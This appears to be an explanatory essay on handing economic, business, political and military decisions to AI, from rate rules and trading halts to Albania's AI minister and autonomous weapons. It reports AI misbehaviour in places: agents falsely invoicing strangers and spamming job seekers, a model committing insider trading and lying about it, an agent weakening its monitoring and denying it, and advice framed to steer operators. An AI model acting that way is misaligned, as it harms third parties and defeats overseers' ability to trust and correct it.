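Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for years, and in the data from those years each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A system trained on those data might recommend raising inflation to 6% to bring unemployment down from 5% to 3%. This would work only until people came to expect 6% inflation. Unemployment would then return to 5%, with inflation four points higher than before. More data from the earlier years would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal that it depends on what people expect.

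The critique matters less for small decisions. A lender that changes the terms of one loan does not alter how the country borrows. Economists can also model how people form expectations instead of relying on past correlations. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest connecting the authorities' AI systems to those of the banks, so that a supervisor could ask how each would react to a shock or a new rule. This might reveal in advance that many banks would sell at once. However, a bank benefits from looking calm, and its system may answer a hypothetical question differently from how it would act if the bank's survival were at stake.

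Banks also react to one another. Suppose a bank can sell its risky assets now at a loss of $5 million. If it keeps them, it gains $2 million if the market recovers but loses $40 million if the market crashes. With a crash probability of *p*, the expected loss from keeping them is 40*p* − 2(1 − *p*) million dollars, which exceeds the $5 million loss from selling when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%. Banks with different models reach that threshold at different times, and some buy what others sell. If they all use the same vendor's model, they sell at the same time, which can itself cause a crash.

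Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small shocks but speed up large ones, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. A few calm years would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made the market safer.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents built on one underlying model. If 1,000 firms use separate models that each fail independently on 1% of days, about ten fail on a typical day. If they share one model with the same failure rate, the average is still ten a day, but none fails on 99% of days and all 1,000 fail on the rest, which can take down the whole market at once.

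Crises are also too rare to provide much evidence. For an event that happens once in 43 years, the rule of three requires 129 crisis-free years. Pooling three years of data from 43 countries would not provide 129 independent trials, because crises spread across borders and countries using the same system would share its faults.

### Setting interest rates

A central bank's choice of interest rate looks much easier to automate than a bank rescue. Many central banks have a published inflation target, often 2%, and statisticians measure inflation every month. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule that roughly matched what the US Federal Reserve had been doing:

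*i* = 2 + *π* + 0.5(*π* − 2) + 0.5*y*

Here *i* is the interest rate, *π* is inflation and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. The first 2 is the inflation-adjusted interest rate assumed to neither speed up nor slow down the economy. With inflation at 2% and no output gap, the rule sets a rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the rate rises to 7%. Because the rate rises by more than inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and spending slows.

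A spreadsheet could apply this rule. Businesses could predict the interest rates it would produce, and political pressure could not bring about a cut before an election. If officials tend to give in to such pressure or react too late, a mechanical rule might do better.

However, nobody can observe the output gap directly. If economists estimate that output is 3% below its sustainable level when it is exactly at that level, the rule sets the rate 1.5 points too low. Better forecasting could reduce this error, but the Federal Reserve would still have to decide how to weigh its two mandated goals, stable prices and maximum employment, when they conflict. Suppose an oil shock raises inflation to 5% and leaves output 4% below its sustainable level. Taylor's rule gives a rate of 6.5%, but doubling the weight on output gives 4.5%. The lower rate would protect more jobs but do less to control inflation.

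Officials also depart from rules in emergencies. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a total of 1.5 percentage points at two unscheduled meetings, before the pandemic showed up in official output figures. In a deep slump, the rule can prescribe a rate far below zero. Central banks can hardly go that low, so they have bought bonds instead, which the rule does not cover.

Automating rate decisions would save almost nothing, because a committee that meets about every six weeks costs very little compared with the damage a wrong rate can do, so the case for automation depends on whether the rule would produce better decisions. A sensible compromise is to publish the rate the rule prescribes and have the committee explain any departure from it. The US House of Representatives passed a bill along these lines in 2015, which the Federal Reserve opposed as a threat to its independence,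 but it never became law. The Federal Reserve has since published the rates that several simple rules would prescribe, which lets outsiders question its choices without binding it.

### Order limits, kill switches and trading halts

People cannot approve each trade because markets move too fast, so they rely on controls that stop trading automatically or at the press of a button.

| Control | What triggers it | What it cannot repair |
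|---|---|---|
| Order limit | An order that would break a preset limit on price, size or total exposure | Bad orders that stay within the limits |
| Kill switch | A person or program that detects abnormal losses or order volumes at one firm | Completed trades and the positions the firm still holds |
| Halt in one share | A price that stays at the edge of a permitted band | The cause of the move, and trading in related products |
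| Market-wide halt | In the US, a fall in the S&P 500 share index of 7%, 13% or 20% since the previous day's close | Losses, bankruptcies and selling that resumes afterwards |

In the US, market falls of 7% and 13% normally pause trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. A pause gives investors time to check the news and raise cash. It can also change their behaviour beforehand, which is consistent with the Lucas critique. In January 2016, China introduced a scheme that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the second limit. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

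Using a kill switch can itself be dangerous. If a firm has bought shares and is about to make an offsetting sale, stopping its software at that moment leaves it exposed to a fall in the price. The firm needs another way to manage the positions it already holds.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and trading halts can't substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. This conclusion follows almost directly from their proof's assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, but it is still a useful warning against relying on a halt to undo damage. They recommend limiting in advance how many firms depend on the same model.

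### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order software. The account below follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

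1. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using one old function, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on eight servers. The code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
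3. From 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. The eighth server then processed 212 customer orders with Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending new orders after the originals had been filled.
5. Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

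In about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The errors also affected other investors, because the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders in about 40 seconds. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market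 opened but could not quickly tell where it came from.

A tight limit would sometimes interrupt legitimate trading, which costs a broker money. But Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted, so it could have afforded many false alarms. A simple comparison of orders entering and leaving the software would also have exposed the fault, since 212 had gone in and millions had come out. A market-wide halt would probably not have helped, because Knight was buying and selling in similar amounts, so its trades were unlikely to move the whole index by 7%.

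Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time, but this revealed nothing because the trading programme that used the code did not begin until 1 August. In earlier reviews, Knight had mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked, and had not considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. It also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

US rules already required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceeded preset financial limits. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under those rules. Power Peg's code contained no AI. An AI trader could fail in less familiar ways, but the same limits would stop it because checking the number of orders and their dollar value doesn't require understanding the fault.

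### When a crisis moves faster than people

An automatic stop can limit one firm's mistakes, but in a financial crisis sound banks may need cash within minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that keeping a human in the loop could make a crisis more likely. If banks' AI systems predict that the central bank will respond too slowly, the banks have a reason to sell early. The two economists therefore propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when market indicators cross set thresholds.

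In the example of the bank that could sell at a $5 million loss, suppose access to such a loan halves the bank's loss in a crash to $20 million. The bank should then sell only if the probability of a crash exceeds 32%, up from 17%. The promise of a loan can therefore prevent a run even if no bank ever borrows.

Automatic lending also encourages banks to take more risk, and traders who would profit from the lending might try to push the indicator over the threshold that triggers it. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest requiring collateral and lending less than it is worth, for example $80 against assets worth $100. With a cap on total automatic lending, officials would decide whether to lend more. The proposal is convincing for sound banks that are short of cash. For a bank that can't repay, automatic lending may only increase the eventual loss, and somebody still has to decide who bears it.

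A more cautious authority might use AI only for advice, but the two economists warn that this may make less difference than it seems. Officials may not understand the AI's model of the financial system, and the AI may offer them one option that looks sensible and another that could end in disaster. Suppose a finance minister has until the Asian markets open to accept such a recommendation. The minister can formally refuse, but nobody in the room can tell whether refusing is safe, so in practice the advice becomes the decision.

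An optimising system might learn to present its options this way to keep its operators from choosing one it rates lower. Operators can realistically reject the system's advice only if they have an alternative ready. An authority can protect itself by having staff prepare their own plan before they see the system's, and by consulting systems from different vendors. It should also rehearse cases in which the advice is wrong.

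### AI agents that run businesses

A small shop looks like a much easier test because its profit is measurable, its mistakes are usually cheap and its owner can close it. Andon Labs, a start-up that lets AI agents run businesses, created *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models manage a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of about $15,500 over five runs.

AI models have done worse in the real economy. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported the results of 15 real businesses that AI models had devised and run. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, largely on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average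 loss of $89, although it sold nothing and turned away paying customers.

That ranking reflects the choice of measure more than the models' ability. Profit over 77 hours is a poor proxy for a sound business because new firms usually spend money before they earn any. By this measure, a business that closed on the first morning would have ranked above all the models. No human team ran businesses under the same rules for comparison.

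Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026, while people make the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona obtained permits and arranged suppliers, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs attributed these purchases to old orders dropping out of the text the model could take into account. The café was still unprofitable in November, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the café's takings.

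Some of these faults can be fixed by ordinary means. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by a Claude model. The shop lost money at first, but by late 2025 it rarely had a loss-making week. Newer models and better records helped, as did requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

The agent still came close to signing a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, before a staff member noticed. A second AI agent, which Anthropic had appointed as the shop's chief executive, had enthusiastically approved the contract. It also granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so the second was a poor check on the first.

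Profit is a dangerous objective without limits on how to pursue it. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the company voided the invoices. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Telling a model to obey the law may not be enough. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which a language model, told to maximise profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it. That model is now old, but the two instructions can still conflict.

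Even a small shop makes consequential decisions about its workers. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that an agent called Luna dismissed a worker in San Francisco who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. The dismissal may have been fair, but a manager that forgets its own rules can't be relied on to apply them equally. Waiting a day for a person to confirm a dismissal would do a shop very little harm.

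The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safer arrangement for a vending business in the New York office of Reflection, an AI company. The agent handles stock and prices, but controls outside the model cap its spending and require a person to approve bank transfers. Knight had no such independent limit. But spending caps protect the owner's money and would not have stopped the false invoices, which billed other people. An agent that can bill customers, sign contracts or dismiss staff needs separate limits on each of those powers.

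## Can political and military decisions meet the conditions?

A shop owner can cap an AI agent's spending without the agent's agreement, but governments help write the rules that limit them, which makes all three conditions harder to meet. Suppose a state uses software to draw its electoral districts. People disagree about the objective because compact districts, close contests and seats in proportion to votes often require different maps. The domain is hard to bound because the map helps determine who will write the next electoral law. Human override may be unreliable because the legislators who could reject the map may owe their seats to it. Better software would not solve these problems, because it would only improve at drawing whichever map its owners wanted.

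Two proposals would hand over part of a political decision and leave the rest to people. One uses betting markets and the other borrows from the law on public agencies. Raising a state pension age from 67 to 68 is a hard test for both, because it affects nearly everyone and its results take decades to appear.

### Voting on goals, betting on means

The economist Robin Hanson calls his proposed form of government futarchy, and sets it out in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). For the pension age, it would work roughly like this:

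1. Elected representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare.
2. Someone proposes raising the age to 68.
3. Traders bet on future welfare in two markets. Bets in the first count only if the age rises, and bets in the second only if it stays the same. The market for the path not taken cancels its trades and returns the money.
4. If the first market clearly predicts higher welfare than the second, the proposal becomes law.

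AI systems could do most of the trading, so machines would in effect choose the policies while people chose the goals.

Suppose the measure counts only income, and the markets predict a score of 103 if the age rises and 101 if it doesn't. The age then rises. But working longer also costs people health and free time. If traders expect the reform to raise an income index by 2 points and lower an index of health and free time by 3, and income has a weight of *w* in the measure, the expected change in welfare is:

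2*w* − 3(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 3

This is positive only when *w* is above 0.6. Anyone who knows these figures can treat the vote on the weights as a vote on pensions, so the dispute over pensions continues as a dispute over the weights. Voting on the weights still has some value, because the same weights would apply to hundreds of policies, and a group that skews them to win on pensions may lose on hospitals or roads. However, the measure would come under more pressure than most proxies, because every law would depend on it.

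Rich traders might try to get a policy adopted by pushing up its price. Hanson replies that they would be offering easy profits to better-informed traders, who would push the price back down. He tested this with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), where traders with an incentive to raise the price did not make it less accurate. But a company that stands to gain billions from a law could spend far more than any participant in a laboratory experiment.

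A human override can distort the market's predictions. Suppose officials block a reform that the market favours whenever a confidential forecast predicts a weak economy. Suppose also that the reform has no effect, and that welfare will be 110 in a strong economy and 90 in a weak one. Traders who know how the officials behave will predict 110 if the reform goes ahead and 90 if it doesn't, so the market will show a 20-point benefit from a reform that does nothing. Deciding some proposals by lottery, and counting only the bets on those, would remove the distortion, but few governments would set a pension age that way. They could instead give up the power to block reforms, but voters would then have no override except changing the measure for later decisions.

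Futarchy looks more promising where results can be measured quickly and people accept the measure. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency project, has used prediction markets for its own decisions since 2023, with the price of its token as the measure. Holders can see that price at any moment and sell if they dislike the objective, which is much easier than leaving a national pension system.

### Delegating under law

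Legislatures already hand decisions to agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes US administrative law, which governs those agencies, as a model for using AI systems to govern AI. An agency can drift from its purpose while its overseers lack the expertise to notice, and an AI system can do the same. The law responds with several requirements:

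- Congress must state an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.
- The agency must announce a proposed rule and consider the public's comments.
- It must consider the whole record of evidence and give its true reasons.
- Courts can review whether it did so.

Under these rules, Congress could let an AI system calculate the pension age from a formula set in law, but could not instruct it to choose whatever age is best. If the law promised an average of 18 years of retirement, and people aged 68 lived to 86 on average, software could calculate a pension age of 68. Congress would still decide disputed questions, such as whether manual workers, who tend to die younger, should be able to retire earlier. Denmark has linked its pension age to life expectancy since 2006, though its parliament still votes on each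 increase.

An AI system would need a much tighter principle than US courts have required for agencies, because it might not apply the limits that officials assume a loose phrase implies. The courts have accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest", and since 1935 they have rarely struck down a law for delegating too much.

Court review is the most useful part of the model because judges do not need to be experts. In 1981 the US road safety regulator dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the regulator had acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why it did not require airbags instead. The judges could reach that ruling without deciding how many lives airbags would save. Similarly, a court could ask an AI system's operator why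 a pension forecast ignored an obvious alternative.

Judges also need to know that the stated reasons are the real ones. Caputo suggests that studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could provide a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies. This is optimistic about current methods, given that an OpenAI agent weakened the company's monitoring and then denied it. But software has a clear advantage over a human official, because it can be rerun with different inputs. If the stated reason for raising the pension age is that people are living longer, a court can have someone rerun the system with a lower life expectancy and see whether the decision changes.

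Caputo applies the model to three tasks, in work he presents as preliminary. An AI system could research and propose the thresholds at which a developer must test an AI model for dangerous abilities, and an accountable person would accept or reject them. It could decide where to send the teams that attack AI models to find their flaws, if it explained its choices and a person approved any huge shift. And if access to computing power becomes essential to modern life, people may need procedural rights against the system that rations it, as they have when an agency distributes benefits. The first example is the least settled, because Caputo also lists critical risk thresholds among the matters that people may have to design themselves.

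The model assumes that legislators and judges can still tell when something has gone wrong. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines what happens if a future AI authority is so much more capable than people that they can no longer tell. Suppose a legislature, a court and an auditor each miss 20% of abuses. If their misses are independent, only eight abuses in 1,000 get past all three. If all three rely on the same ability to understand the system, and that ability fails, they miss the same 200. Rost thinks better institutions could keep such an authority within its scope and make it resilient. He sees no institutional fix if citizens cannot follow the authority's reasons or cannot effectively contest its power, and he considers the latter a problem even if the authority treats them well. He also cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more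 than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister to manage and award all public tenders, according to The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that a week later Diella's avatar told parliament it was "not here to replace people, but to help them".

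More than a year on, Diella apparently still awards no contracts. It began as a chatbot in January 2025, and Rama now says it will "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In the latest official account, a speech of 17 November 2026 that appears in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system was about to start and that Diella was being prepared to help with technical specifications, spending limits and the assessment of bids. It would also assemble companies' paperwork from more than 40 public registers, but people would keep making the decisions.

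The economy minister appears to be aiming for autumn 2027, judging by the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella soon. According to Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, the government already uses AI for the more modest task of translating Albanian legislation and aligning it with EU law, which lawyers can check clause by clause.

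Charter 97 cites German foreign-policy experts who credited Diella in December with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with the government's statement that it has yet to build the system. Any improvement may have another explanation. Rama says that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If he is right, nearly all of that progress came before Diella, and any later measurement of its effect should start from 2.4%.

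The people who run the system are a bigger concern. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The investigation was still under way on Diella's first anniversary, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The reported accusations don't include tampering with Diella, but a procurement system needs an operator with no stake in who wins the contracts.

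Even an honest operator would not be enough to prevent corruption if the software only scores bids. An official can rig a tender before any bid arrives by requiring a feature that only one supplier offers. Software that scores the bids flawlessly will then choose that supplier, and the result will look fair. Three steps would do far more against corruption than giving a chatbot the rank of minister: Albania could publish draft specifications for rivals to challenge, log every change to the software, and let losing bidders ask an outside body to rerun the evaluation.

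### What human control of a weapon requires

Some weapons come close to meeting the three conditions. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic guns that protect ships from incoming threats. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without AI. The crew activates the gun and sets limits, such as the speed and angle of approach, and the gun then tracks and shoots whatever fits them. Missiles arrive too fast for the crew to approve each shot, so the crew controls the gun mainly by setting the limits, though it can also physically disable the gun. But the limits only approximate hostility, so the gun will also destroy a friendly target that fits them.

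A loitering munition has looser bounds. It circles over an area, searching for a class of target such as enemy radars, and dives into one that fits. People choose the area and the class, but nobody approves the particular target. Schraagen argues that people still remain in control because they set the boundaries in a planning process that can involve hundreds of people over months. This fairly describes a carefully planned attack on isolated military equipment. It is less reassuring where civilians live, because families may move into a building after planners have approved the boundaries.

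Campaigners and diplomats want "meaningful human control" over weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), divide this into three requirements, none of which is met just by pressing a button to approve a strike. First, a person must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon. Second, that person must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon must have been tested realistically and its operators trained to use it.

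A human supervisor also brings back the delay and errors that organisations automate to avoid. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* calls this something of a paradox. If commanders won't accept the delay, the supervisor ends up approving the system's decisions without properly checking them.

It can also be hard to say where the decision happens. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English council whose software identified older people at risk of falling. Project staff reminded one another that a person, not the software, decided each person's care by telephone, but the software determined who got a call. Targeting software can have similar influence by selecting which buildings or people an officer considers.

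The best-known account of people quickly approving an AI system's decisions is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), published in +972 Magazine. It cites unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, up to 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

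A high rate of strikes does not prove that review was careless. If a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, reviewing each for 30 minutes takes 500 hours of work, or about 42 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. A large military can staff that, but it may lack independent information on 1,000 targets. If reviewers consult the same database as the software, even a careful reviewer can confirm an outdated entry.

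### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

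These accounts could all be partly true. If an old record listed the school as a military building, a person working without AI could have approved the same strike. AI might still have contributed by producing targets from old records faster than anyone could recheck them, or by making an outdated entry look like new intelligence. Even if a human made the final decision, investigators would still need to establish how old the intelligence was, who gave the warnings and to whom, and what the person who approved the strike saw and for how long.

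After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to give experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that they left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

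Much will depend on how the text defines an autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department's definition is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, which includes the ships' guns of the 1970s. Schraagen discusses stricter definitions that require a weapon to change its own rules or set its own goals, which no weapon in use today does. Neither kind of definition would cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve. A text limited to autonomous weapons could therefore leave out systems such as Maven, and the experts would need separate rules on how old target data may be and what a reviewer must check.

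### Losing control one system at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of these systems as a whole even if each one had a working override and none disobeyed anyone. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over the work, institutions can neglect people with less harm to themselves.

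When people do all the work, a general strike stops the country, so the government has to listen. If AI did 90% of the work, the same strike would stop only a tenth of it, and workers would lose most of their leverage even though they still had the right to strike.

Overrides can become ineffective in a similar way. Suppose 100 firms let AI run their hiring and pay. If they all gave those decisions back to people, each firm would gain $2 million a year, because workers would be paid more and buy more. But a firm that did so alone would lose $5 million to its competitors. Each firm can therefore turn its AI off but has a financial reason not to.

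A law could bind all 100 at once, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same change affects politics. Firms that profit from automation can pay for lobbying, and officials may depend on AI for advice about the law. By then, people may also have lost the skill to do the work themselves. Citizens could use AI to organise and argue for their interests, which is a serious objection to the most pessimistic version of this argument, though it would help less if they had little bargaining power beyond their votes.

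Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which include most of politics. They want institutions to reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

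Albania's procurement system fits their view of the pace, since the government was only starting to build it 14 months after announcing an AI minister. Institutions have also taken decisions back from AI systems. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model after a pilot, and California ordered Waymo off its freeways. In both cases, though, people were still doing the same job alongside the machine. Australia's aged-care assessors still could not override their system a year after losing that power, despite the Ombudsman's criticism.

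A slow pace helps only if institutions use the time, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on rapid change. Their case is still largely theoretical, and nobody has shown that a society has passed a point from which it could not recover. Governments could look for early signs by recording which decisions they have taken back from AI systems and how long it took. They could also rehearse switching off several agencies' systems on the same day, because an agency that passes such a drill alone may have managed only by borrowing staff and data from another agency whose system was still running.
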